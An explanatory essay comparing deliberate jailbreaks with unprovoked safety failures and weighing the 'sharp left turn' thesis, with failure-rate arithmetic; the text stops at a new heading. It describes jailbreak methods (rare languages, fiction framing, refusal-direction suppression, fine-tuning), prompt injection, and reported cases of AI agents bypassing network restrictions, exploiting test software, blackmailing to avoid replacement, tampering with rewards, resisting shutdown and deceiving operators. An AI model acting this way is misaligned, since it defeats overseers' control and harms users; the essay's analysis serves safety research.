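# Attacks on AI safety training and failures that nobody provokes: which bears on the claim that capabilities outrun alignment

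## Two ways a model's safety can fail

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and to act within its developer's rules. It comes after the stage in which the model acquires most of its abilities. People can break it on purpose, and it can also fail without an attack, in situations the developers did not foresee. Writers on AI risk cite both kinds of failure to support the thesis that capabilities carry over to new situations further than alignment does. Alignment here means the match between what a system does and what its developers intend.

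In a typical example of the deliberate kind, a user asks a chatbot for help with a crime and gets a refusal. The user then recasts the request as a scene from a novel, and keeps changing the framing until one version gets an answer. The unprovoked kind is easiest to see in an agent, a language model with tools that let it carry out long tasks by itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that staff set to work on a public research benchmark and told to post its results only on an internal channel. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results publicly. The agent followed those, and to do so it got past restrictions meant to keep it off the outside network, although nobody had asked it to bypass them.

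### What safety training adds

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its network. The usual objective is to predict the next word, and it applies to a passage about poisons just as it does to any other text. To predict well across much of the internet, the model has to learn a good deal of grammar, fact and code. Capabilities also come from later training and from extra computation when the model is used. Recent gains have come increasingly from these two sources, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts.

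Safety training usually begins with demonstrations. Developers pair harmful requests with the answers they want, often refusals, and train the model to produce similar answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback follows. People judge the model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The reward model then scores far more new outputs than people could, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. In some versions, another AI system replaces the human judges.

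Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan, that a model that refused everything would be harmless but useless. Developers therefore have to teach a model which requests to refuse, and they do so largely through examples. The model may learn to refuse too many requests or too few. In *Position*, a paper on how to limit what models can do, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) note that refusals sometimes spread to harmless requests, and warn that a reward model may misjudge domains from which it saw no examples.

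The same paper distinguishes between suppressing a capability and removing it. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that demonstrations and human feedback mostly suppress capabilities. A model that declines to explain something dangerous generally still has the knowledge in its weights, so an attacker only has to get past the refusal. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), safety training still improves behaviour substantially but does not give complete protection.

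### Searching for a failure and running into one

Adversarial removal happens when someone deliberately makes a model lose its safety behaviour, either by searching for an input that causes the loss or by changing the model's weights. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained model do what it was trained to refuse, without changing the model itself. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reviews jailbreaks found by programs that search automatically for text that will make the model comply, and jailbreaks written by people who wrap the request in a template or a piece of fiction.

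An attacker who can change a model's weights has less need for clever wording. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can do this, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Researchers have also intervened directly in a model's internal activity. Arditi and colleagues found a dominant direction in this activity that accompanies refusal, and when they suppressed it, the refusals stopped.

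Spontaneous failure is unsafe behaviour that nobody tried to cause, in a situation different from those the model trained on. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. It may lie in the language, the tools, the length of the task or an odd combination of instructions. Some difference always exists, and OpenAI concedes that its test conditions will never perfectly match those of actual use.

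It is common to sort failures by intention alone. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), for instance, safety deals with accidental or unintended behaviour and security with deliberate attack. Intention is a sensible place to start, but a case can be free of bad intent and still reveal nothing about how a model's training carries over to new situations. Three questions do the sorting better:

- Was someone searching for the failure?
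- Did anyone change the model's weights?
- Was the situation new to the model?

Search matters because a person who tries enough inputs may find one that ordinary users would never produce. A change of weights matters because the model that misbehaves is then no longer the one that came out of safety training. Novelty matters because a model that fails in a situation its training covered well has not learned what it was taught, so there is no question of how far that learning generalizes. These three factors do not always occur together, as some generic cases show.

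| Case | Was someone searching? | Did anyone change the weights? | Was the situation new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt that a program optimized until the model complied | Yes | No | Usually: the text tends to be unlike normal input |
| A plain harmful request in a rare language | No, unless the user picked the language for that purpose | No | New to safety training, though not to pretraining |
| Harmless retraining that weakens refusals | No | Yes | Not necessarily: the model may answer requests it used to refuse |
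| A researcher's staged scenario | Yes, though nobody need tell the model to misbehave | No | Usually |
| A long, ordinary conversation | No | No | Each message may be familiar and the length unfamiliar |

The optimized prompt is adversarial removal, and the long conversation, if it ends badly, is spontaneous failure. The other cases are harder to classify. Harmless retraining isn't an attack, because nobody wanted to weaken the refusals, but it doesn't fit the definition of spontaneous failure either, because the model has changed and the requests may be old ones. Siddiqui and colleagues mention a related problem with attempts to delete a capability outright, which can return by accident as well as through deliberate effort.

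Staged scenarios are also hard to classify, for a different reason. Carter Musheno describes the usual design in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Researchers give a model a goal and access to tools or sensitive information, then add conflicting instructions, a threat of shutdown or a chance to escape oversight. Musheno calls these "stress tests, not ordinary interactions". The researchers are looking for situations in which the model fails, but unlike in a jailbreak, what the model does in those situations may be something nobody requested.

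An unsafe answer to a request in a rare language can be the result of an attack or a failure that nobody provoked, depending on who is asking and why. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 harmful English requests into nine other languages and tested them on ChatGPT and GPT-4. In English, both models gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time. In the three languages with the least text online, the averages were about 15% for ChatGPT and 10% for GPT-4. Deng and colleagues call this the unintentional scenario, since a speaker of Bengali or Swahili could bypass the safeguards without meaning to. They then counted each of the same translated requests as a success for an attacker if it produced an unsafe answer in any of the languages, and the rates rose to 45% and 27%. The increase came entirely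 from letting the attacker try each request in several languages.

Those models are old, and "unintentional" describes only how the user gets past the safeguards. The requests came from collections that testers built to provoke models. Still, the experiment separates a weakness from the search that exploits it more cleanly than most experiments do.

Most jailbreak tests treat each request on its own. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* points out that such tests cannot show whether safety behaviour weakens as a conversation goes on. Musheno cites work by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that it can weaken after repeated prompts that push a model towards self-reflection or emotionally sensitive subjects.

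### Why a model fails when nobody provokes it

A spontaneous failure can happen when safety training does not carry over to a new situation. Rare languages are the plainest example. Deng and colleagues explain their result by the order of training. The models picked up many languages in pretraining, while safety training concentrated on English. A model could then understand a request in Bengali well enough to answer it, but be less likely to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses uncommon languages to illustrate how safety measures can fail to generalize. Shah and colleagues describe a subtler version called goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns an unintended goal that happened to fit the training data. They imagine a system whose developers reward it when reviewers accept its code. "Write good code" and "get code accepted" may both fit everything it saw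 in training, but they lead to different behavior once reviewers become less careful.

In other cases the training generalizes, but it has taught the model a bad incentive. People who rate answers tend to favour those that agree with them, so training can reward a model for flattery. If that model then praises a weak argument on a subject it never met in training, it has generalized well from a flawed reward, and better generalization would make the problem worse. Shah and colleagues classify this as specification gaming, their term for a flaw in the reward or the training data that gives a system an incentive its designers did not want. They cite an experiment in which models trained on opportunities for minor gaming of this kind occasionally went on to tamper with the code that set their own reward.

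Other failures are mistakes of competence. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. A present-day example is the AI system that mistook a joke for advice and suggested glue to keep cheese on a pizza. They attribute mistakes to missing ability or information and see more capable systems as a large part of the solution. If a model blunders because a situation is unfamiliar, its capabilities have failed to generalize, which is, if anything, evidence against the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment.

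Strictly speaking, alignment has failed to generalize only when the model learned the right lesson from safety training but did not apply it in a new situation.

The causes are hard to tell apart in practice. Shah and colleagues separate mistakes from the rest by asking where the reason for the harm lies. If it lies in the system or its training, they call it intrinsic, even when the model could not state it and researchers would have to find it in the model's internal activity. If it lies in surroundings that the system had no information about, they call it extrinsic. Their example is a normally funny joke told to a user who is at a funeral and has not said so. This test identifies mistakes, but it is much less useful for telling whether a model failed to generalize a lesson from training or generalized a bad one. They also admit that their two kinds of intrinsic reason, faulty inputs to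 training and flawed "cognition" from other causes, may not be clearly separable.

The causes of a safety failure can be hard to separate, as they are with OpenAI's agent. It spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions, where earlier models had given up, which looks like the result of an incentive to finish the task by almost any means. But OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer, which suggests a lack of competence. If the agent's safety training, like the evaluations it had passed, dealt mainly with shorter tasks, then the failure was also partly because that training did not carry over to longer ones. All three causes may have contributed, and OpenAI's account of the incident does not establish how much each one did.

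### Misuse and misalignment

The distinction between attacks and spontaneous failures does not match the distinction between misuse and misalignment in several cases. Misuse is harm that a person does with an AI system as the tool. Misalignment, in Shah and colleagues' definition, occurs when the system itself knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, where "knowingly" has the broad sense of the intrinsic reasons above. Whether a failure is misuse or misalignment therefore depends on whether the person or the system is the adversary, not on how the failure came about.

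Many attacks involve no misuse. Companies employ testers to jailbreak their own models so that they can fix the weaknesses, which harms nobody. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a website or database that an agent will read, turning the agent against its user. Shah and colleagues define misuse by the user's intentions, so prompt injection doesn't count, because the user is the victim.

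Misuse can also happen without an attack. Someone might ask for something harmful in a rare language and get an answer at the first attempt, without removing any safeguard. Misuse does not require a failure of alignment either, at least where alignment means doing what the user wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a future system with general, human-like abilities would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse even if it were aligned. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk, but that developers could in principle find techniques that do not. Papers also differ in what they call misuse. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* includes a user who innocently relies on wrong medical advice, which Shah and colleagues would call a mistake.

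Spontaneous failure and misalignment overlap more, but they are not the same. The overloaded power line is a spontaneous failure if the grid conditions were new to the agent, but it is not a case of misalignment. The flattering model is misaligned even on the questions it trained on, where nothing is new. Shah and colleagues say their categories can mix, and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the developer's control.

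## What the thesis that capabilities outrun alignment claims

The thesis comes mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the risks of advanced AI for two decades and now wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. The best-known statement of it is *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), by Nate Soares of MIRI. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same claim that year in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Both write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can master almost any field, and hardly discuss chatbots.

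Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI whose abilities generalize so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology. The team would not need to train it for its most impressive feats, just as humans landed on the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Soares calls this transition a "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's alignment will fail to carry over when it happens. He thinks alignment is possible and sees it as a fairly normal scientific problem whose hard parts almost nobody is working on.

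### How the argument runs

The argument starts from the claim that capabilities generalize because very different tasks teach many of the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making plans that work. Soares compares this to arithmetic, where a few simple rules explain what happens whenever people pool their apples and divide them up again. A system trained on enough tasks will tend to settle into this common structure from many different starting points. According to Yudkowsky, training pushes it there because a system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and the training algorithm then corrects whatever produced them.

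Nothing similar pulls the system's goals towards the ones its developers intended. Accurate beliefs and good planning are useful for almost any goal, so learning them doesn't determine the system's goal. Soares calls the goal a "free parameter". Developers reward behaviour that looks right, but a system with an unintended goal gets the same reward if that goal fits the training data. Experiments on goal misgeneralization have produced small versions of this problem.

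The last step concerns rules that developers have already trained into a system. For almost any goal, a system is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, so a rule such as "let the operators shut you down" conflicts with the system's other goals. Yudkowsky compares training in such a rule to teaching a machine that has learned arithmetic to make one exception, 222 + 222 = 555. Training might produce that answer on familiar exercises, but he expects the exception to fail on new problems.

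Soares illustrates this with a fictional team called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems readily pursue objectives that the operators describe in English. OpenMind trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, as practice for leaving the world undisturbed. They also learn to answer moral questions as well as any other kind. The team concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system makes the sharp left turn. It still avoids convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, as OpenMind trained it to, but its training to accept shutdown stops working. It starts to resist shutdown and to deceive its operators when deception is useful.

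The same team taught both lessons, which differ in whether they help the system get things done. The story is only an illustration, and Soares says he is largely summarizing his position rather than defending it. He also grants that human developers have a better chance than a blind process would, because they can foresee such problems.

Yudkowsky argues that developers can't train a system in the dangerous situation itself, because they would have to let a powerful system try to deceive or kill them and then penalize it for succeeding. They have to train it in safe conditions and hope that what it learns carries over to dangerous ones. He adds that becoming more intelligent is itself a distribution shift, because it gives a system options that it never had before.

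Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, broke the scenario into separate claims. Three of these claims are that capabilities will generalize to many domains, that alignment techniques which used to work will fail during the transition, and that people will be unable to intervene because they notice too late or cannot find a fix in time. In their version, abilities in different domains need not improve together or in a sudden jump. Smooth progress in AI is therefore not enough to refute the thesis, although it would give people more time to intervene.

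MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) restates the case for a general audience and puts more weight on the difference between behaviour and goals. An AI can answer an ethics test the way its developers want without having human values. MIRI compares such an AI to a tiger trained not to eat its trainer. The tiger has learned to associate certain actions with certain outcomes, but it doesn't value the trainer's life as the trainer does, and the training may fail if the tiger gets hungry enough.

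### The analogy with evolution

Soares and Yudkowsky both use human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection shaped the ancestors of modern humans for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives. Those ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their environment this behaviour served their fitness well. Modern people, unlike those ancestors, can reason about genes, but they have not adopted genetic fitness as their goal, and they invented contraception. Yudkowsky stresses that human behaviour served genetic fitness well enough for tens of thousands of years, even after farming began, and that the break came only with a later burst of technology.

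Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the inference from this history to AI. He argues that evolution shapes the genome, which determines how people learn, but each generation has to acquire its skills and values afresh. People born today are therefore new systems that learned from different data than their ancestors did. Two systems trained on different data usually differ more than a single trained system does when its inputs change, and the question about AI is whether a single system will keep behaving well after such a change. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have attached a reward to that concept, whereas AI systems do encounter human values during training.

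Yudkowsky anticipated such objections. He answered that evolution is the only known case in which an outer optimization process produced a general intelligence, and that critics give too much weight to cases in which this did not happen. But a single case, with a mechanism unlike AI training, can't support much of a forecast, though it does show that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce a capable agent that pursues another. The argument about shared structure and free goals doesn't depend on the analogy with evolution.

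Steven Byrnes (2025), who works on AI safety and neuroscience, shares some of Pope's doubts about the usual analogy and offers a replacement in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. He imagines a minor deity, Ev, designing humans 100,000 years ago and wanting them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a learning algorithm and some innate drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain. She tests the design in the Africa of the time, leaves it to run, and returns to find ice cream, video games and drugs that suppress the hunger she installed. Ev stands for AI programmers, and what a human learns in a lifetime stands for AI training. This addresses Pope's complaint that the usual analogy compares the wrong things.

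People surprised Ev by inventing things that put them in situations she had not planned for, which Byrnes calls a self-generated distribution shift. It is less clear that she should be disappointed. Byrnes cites Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who point out that humans have not gone extinct and that most still want children. He replies that Ev is fictional and could have had any of several aims. He concludes only that designers may be surprised, perhaps unpleasantly, by what capable creatures end up doing.

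### A failure without an attacker

In the OpenMind story, the situation is new because the system's own abilities have opened up options that its training did not cover. Nobody writes a jailbreak or retrains the system to weaken its safeguards, and Ev faces no saboteur either.

Soares doesn't say what sets off the sharp left turn, so it is less clear whether anyone changes the weights. More training might cause it, in which case it would resemble the harmless retraining that weakens a model's refusals. Krakovna and colleagues also consider systems that learn outside their training, for instance by writing documents for their own later use, much as human culture changed faster than human genes. In neither case does anyone intend to remove the safety behaviour, so the thesis predicts spontaneous failure.

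The thesis also predicts this failure only at a level of capability that AI may not have reached. Soares means intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack. In early 2025 Byrnes judged that publicly available models fell short of it because they could not, to any significant degree, select good ideas and keep building on them on their own, though he acknowledged that his judgment might already be out of date. Models have improved a great deal since then, and neither Soares nor Byrnes offers a way to measure when a system has reached that level.

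Yudkowsky thinks that some problems will not appear in earnest until a system is strong enough to overpower its operators, because a weaker system never has to choose whether to do so. MIRI makes a similar point about testing. Giving a person power in a board game, when they know someone is watching, doesn't show whether they would abuse real power.

### What would count against the thesis

Soares writes in his footnotes that he would not count it against his view if language models were found to do as well on moral dilemmas as on other questions. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, he writes, but that is no reason to think that cleverer chimpanzees would be more willing to give up their hunger for the sake of genetic fitness. He expects AI systems to improve on various measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, and expects this to create a false sense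 of security.

Soares considers the objection that this makes his view unfalsifiable. He replies that he is naming in advance some results he would not count against his view, partly so that he can point back to the post when people later ask him to change his mind. He concedes that his view has the "inconvenient property" that people who doubt it now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, because most of the early warning evidence he expects is already available. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So might AI that passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he can't specify those thresholds and only hopes to recognize them. A full superintelligence that had never made the turn would convince him he was wrong, but by then it would be too late to matter.

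Naming the results beforehand is fair practice, but it also limits how far anyone can cite present-day failures in support of the thesis. If the good behaviour of today's models is weak evidence about what happens after the turn, their bad behaviour can't be strong evidence either. A jailbreak or a lapse in a present model could still support one of the premises, such as the premise that trained rules are shallow. Yudkowsky allows that researchers might deliberately bring about some of the later problems early, in the laboratory. He thinks this would help only if they predicted the right problems and found solutions that still worked on far more capable systems, and he doubts they would.

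Some of the premises are easier to test than the conclusion. If the argument is right, systems should break their trained rules without provocation more often as they become more capable. The opposite trend would weaken the case for most readers, though perhaps not for Soares.

### The system as its own adversary

In the thesis, the search for a way round the rules would come from the AI itself rather than from an outside attacker. In MIRI's account, an AI with a goal treats people who get in its way as obstacles, just as it would treat a wall. This includes people who want to shut it down or change its goal. MIRI gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which makes a new plan whenever its opponent blocks the old one, without any instinct for self-preservation. A general system that pursued its goals in the real world as persistently would look for ways round its restrictions too.

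This would make attacks partly relevant again. A jailbreak shows that a way past the safety training exists and gives some idea of how hard it is to find. If a capable system were looking for a way past its own rules, weaknesses that ordinary users never come across would matter.

But a person who jailbreaks a model supplies both the wish to break the rules and the search for a way to do it, so their success doesn't show that the model would have searched on its own. To do that, the model would need a lasting goal that the rules obstruct, and it would have to care more about that goal than about the rules. Almost anyone would act badly under enough pain or exhaustion, but decent people try to avoid situations like that. An AI with good values could likewise have exploitable weaknesses and avoid whatever triggers them. An agent that did try to get around the rules might also use means other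 than text supplied from outside, such as reinterpreting its instructions or using a tool that nobody had thought to restrict.

Critics of the thesis reply that present models do not try to jailbreak themselves. The early ChatGPT broke its rules when users worked to make it do so. It didn't steer ordinary conversations towards prompts that would disable its refusals, and when asked about being jailbroken, it tended to oppose it. This seems right about chatbots, but a chatbot has little to gain from escaping its rules, and an agent with a long task may have more. If developers train away every evasion they notice, the training may also favour the evasions they miss.

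OpenAI's agent got past its network restrictions to submit its results, which suggests that this kind of pressure can already affect real systems. But the agent evaded a barrier in its surroundings, which is quite different from searching for inputs that would switch off its own refusals. Researchers have also seen reasoning models argue themselves out of refusing after further training. The argument requires a system with a lasting aim of its own that its safety training obstructs, and neither case involves one.

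### The case that alignment generalizes further

Beren Millidge argues the reverse of the thesis in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024). As Byrnes summarizes the argument, it is usually easier to work out what people want than how to achieve it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still oppose making one. If developers can give an AI human preferences at all, those preferences will cover actions that nobody yet knows how to take. The AI's sense of what people want would then develop faster than its abilities, and when in doubt it could ask or act cautiously.

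Pope questions whether AI capabilities will jump as human capabilities did. As Byrnes reports it, Pope argues that humans surpassed other animals because they could pass on far more of what they had learned, and that language models already learn from that accumulated knowledge, so they have no similar gain left to make.

Soares could accept most of what Millidge says about understanding. He worries that a system may understand what people want without being moved by it, as people who understand genetic fitness are not moved to maximize it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether developers can instil the right preferences, which is a condition of Millidge's argument. A model's good answers about ethics can't settle that, because both sides expect them.

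Byrnes thinks each side is right under different assumptions about how much the AI does on its own. He describes intellectual progress as a loop in which people come up with ideas, select the good ones and build further ideas on those. In early 2025, people still did most of the selecting and building when they worked with AI. While they stay involved, they can say what they want each time a discovery creates a new option, and the optimistic argument looks strong. An AI that ran the whole loop alone would keep moving into situations where nobody had given it feedback. Failed experiments would still correct its mistakes about the world, but nothing would correct its goals in the same way, so its capabilities would generalize further than its alignment.

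Byrnes considers several reasons for optimism and finds none of them persuasive. People may stay in the loop, but he expects developers to build systems that don't need them. An AI might apply its inventiveness only to the problem it was given, a possibility he regards as neither safe by default nor hopeless. Developers also have advantages over Ev, who could not look inside human minds and left her creations unsupervised for 100,000 years. Byrnes replies that some developers will be careless, and that even a careful one would need the AI's motives to survive repeated rounds of new ideas without correction.

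In the discussion under Byrnes's post, a reader objected that developers give AI a far more detailed description of good behaviour than Ev gave humans, and can correct it with each new generation of models if progress stays gradual. Byrnes answered that the sharp left turn had not happened yet, and that observing models that predate it could not resolve the question. His version is therefore nearly as hard to test as Soares's, but it does suggest that how a model behaves over long stretches of work with little supervision is more informative than how it answers a single request, whether hostile or innocent.

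### Jailbreaks and unprovoked deception in the same memo

MIRI cites a wider range of evidence than its theory covers. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, an undated MIRI memo that cites research from 2026, collects examples of AI behaving in ways developers did not want. It reports that a few words have been enough to jailbreak every AI so far, often within hours of release. The same part of the memo describes chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. A mechanic had been using one of them for troubleshooting and translation when it told him that he had brought it to life.

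The memo also covers models acting in pursuit of goals. In staged tests by Lynch and colleagues, models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The memo lists a case involving OpenAI's model o1 under spontaneous deception. In a test of its hacking skills, o1 had to break into a computer and steal a secret file, but a bug kept the computer from starting. The model found a flaw in the testing software, used it to get into the program hosting the test, and had the file copied straight to itself.

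All of these failures bear on the memo's claim about control, because a developer who can't prevent jailbreaks, delusional conversations or cheating lacks control over the system, whatever the cause. They are less consistent as evidence that capabilities outrun alignment. Jailbreaks fit the premise that safety training is shallow, but the attacker supplies the motive and searches for a way past the training. The delusional conversations happened without an attacker, but they may come from training that rewarded flattery rather than from safety training that failed to carry over.

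The o1 case comes closer, because the obstacle was new and nobody had told the model to break into the testing software. But its instructions were to capture a file by hacking, and it did so by a route its testers had not foreseen, which is weak evidence that it had a goal of its own. The memo also cites Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, which found more scheming in more capable models. That trend would be expected if the thesis were true, although Apollo's results come from scenarios that researchers built to see whether models would scheme.

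## What a failure found by search says about ordinary use

MIRI's memo lists jailbreaks alongside failures that nobody provoked. Both show that a model can fail, but they measure different things. To state the difference precisely, let E be the set of all inputs on which a model fails, such as a picture it mislabels or a request it answers but should refuse.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, study two quantities that depend on E for image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. The first is the failure rate, the probability that a random input falls in E. This rate depends on the distribution of inputs, q, which specifies how often each possible input occurs. The second is d(x, E), the distance from a normal input x to the nearest member of E.

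How often a system fails unprovoked depends on its failure rate, because a user with an unusual problem, or an agent in an unfamiliar setting, draws inputs from a new q without aiming at E. An attacker searches for inputs in E and needs to find only one. The thesis that capabilities outrun alignment predicts a high failure rate under the q that a system encounters once its own abilities have given it new options.

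### When the failure rate fixes the distance

In one simple case, the failure rate determines the distance exactly. We can treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each number that describes it. For images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, that space has 3,072 dimensions. If we take a picture that the model labels correctly and add to each of its numbers a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the noisy copies form the distribution q, and μ is the share of them that the model gets wrong.

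Suppose that the model is linear, so that a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones. Noise causes an error only if it pushes the picture across the boundary, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. However many dimensions there are, that part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the model errs when it exceeds d, the distance to the boundary. This gives μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below t. Solving for d gives Ford and colleagues' formula:

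d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, turning a probability back into a position on the curve. That position is negative for error rates below one half, so the minus sign makes the distance positive.

In Ford and colleagues' example, σ is 0.1 and the model gets 1% of noisy pictures wrong. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is about 2.33σ, or 0.23, from the clean picture. A typical noisy picture is much further away, at σ√n, or 5.54 in 3,072 dimensions. Random noise spreads over thousands of directions, most of which don't affect the answer, while an attacker can put the whole change into the one that does.

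If the model instead gets only one noisy picture in a million wrong, Φ⁻¹(0.000001) is about −4.75 and the nearest error is at a distance of about 0.48. That is still about 12 times closer than a typical noisy picture. The failure rate has fallen by a factor of 10,000, but the distance has only doubled. At one error in a billion, the distance would be about 0.60. An attacker who can reach that far will succeed against all three models, so nobody can tell from the success alone which model it was.

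Real classifiers aren't linear, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers error sets of any shape. If a share μ of the noisy pictures fall in the error set E, and μ is below one half, then the median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this limit, so it keeps errors as far away as the failure rate allows. This distance is measured from a typical noisy picture, whereas the distance in the linear formula is measured from the clean one.

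This bound supports an inference in only one direction. If a model errs at a noticeable rate, most noisy inputs must have errors close to them. The converse does not hold, because E might consist of tiny pockets scattered near every picture, which random noise almost never hits. Inferring a failure rate from a successful attack therefore also requires knowing something about the shape of E.

### What happened with image classifiers

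Ford and colleagues tested the linear picture on neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a larger collection. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced errors 1% of the time, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. In one example, noise made a network label a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, so the flat boundary only partly described the errors near this image.

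Networks trained on attacked images also became better at handling noise, and networks trained on noisy images became somewhat harder to attack. Several published defences that had failed to stop attacks did not help with noise either. So for these classifiers, weakness under attack was informative about at least one kind of unprovoked error, namely errors on noisy images.

Resistance to attack was much less informative about other changes. Training on attacked images lowered accuracy on severe contrast changes from about 85% to 55%, and it lowered accuracy in fog too. A handwritten-digit classifier became resistant to small attacks but did no better on noisy images. Another network, trained on noise, was 57% accurate on noisy pictures but only 10% accurate on the same pictures after ordinary image compression, although a person can hardly see the difference. Each of these changes is a different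 q, and resistance to attack predicted the failure rate under only some of them.

### Why text does not fit the picture

Text is discrete, so nobody can add a small amount of Gaussian noise to a sentence. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) say this is the obstacle to applying a method that works on image classifiers to language models. They work instead with the model's internal activations, which can change by small amounts. Ford and colleagues also assume that a corrupted picture keeps its correct label, but changing one word of a request may change whether the model should refuse it.

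There is also no obvious way to measure distance. A jailbreak can be pages long and resemble nothing an ordinary user would write, yet take an attacker very little effort to find. A language model also usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply the next time. E therefore has no sharp boundary, because each request has its own probability of failure.

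The formula for d therefore doesn't apply to chatbots, and neither does the evidence that it roughly holds. But a chatbot's failure rate is still distinct from how easy it is to find a failure. For text, the natural replacement for distance is the number of tries an attacker needs.

### The arithmetic of tries

Suppose a model fails independently on one in a million ordinary requests. Over 100 million requests, it will fail about 100 times with no attacker involved. Someone who makes 10,000 blind attempts, drawn from the same distribution of requests, has about a 1% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000). If a guided search raises the chance of failure per attempt to one in a thousand, the same number of attempts will produce about ten failures on average, and the chance of finding none is below one in 20,000.

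Now compare this model with one that is a thousand times more reliable in ordinary use but equally open to guided search.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure per ordinary request | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| Expected failures in 100 million ordinary requests | 100 | 0.1 |
| Chance that 10,000 blind attempts find a failure | about 1% | about 0.001% |
| Chance that 10,000 guided attempts find a failure | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

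A jailbreak test would give both models the same result. Whether any real models are related in this way is an empirical question, but the result of the guided search doesn't rule it out.

The first two rows also show why a low failure rate is not very reassuring. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that even rare behaviour will occur in systems that answer billions of queries a day. But the thesis predicts that the failure rate will jump when the situation changes, perhaps from one in a million to one in ten, so 100 failures among 100 million familiar requests would fit it poorly. Neither the guided search nor the count of ordinary failures measures that jump.

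Parulekar and Liu treat jailbreaks and goal misgeneralization as two sources of distribution shift, one deliberate and the other incidental, and correctly note that either can make rare failures much more common. But an attacker picks a distribution because it lands in E. An incidental shift isn't selected that way, so its failure rate could be high or low.

Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, can sometimes correct for the search by giving less weight to failures that the search made more likely. If a search produces some input a million times as often as ordinary use does, a failure on that input counts as one millionth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies this method to a model's answers. It samples from deliberately unsafe versions of the model, in which harmful answers are common, and then reweights the results to fit the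 original. It can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does something similar for prompts that make a model consume extreme amounts of computing resources. In tests on twelve models, it first induced the behaviour and then estimated its probability under a reference set of prompts.

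The correction requires knowing how probable each input is in ordinary use, and that isn't known for a jailbreak someone wrote by hand. Even when it is known, estimates for very rare events are unreliable. Parulekar and Liu estimated the probabilities of outputs that tiny models, with one to four layers, produce between one in 100,000 and one in a billion times. They checked the estimates against counts from about four billion random inputs. Methods that searched through text often found nothing and put the probability at zero, while another method tended to overestimate it, especially for the rarest outputs.

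### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

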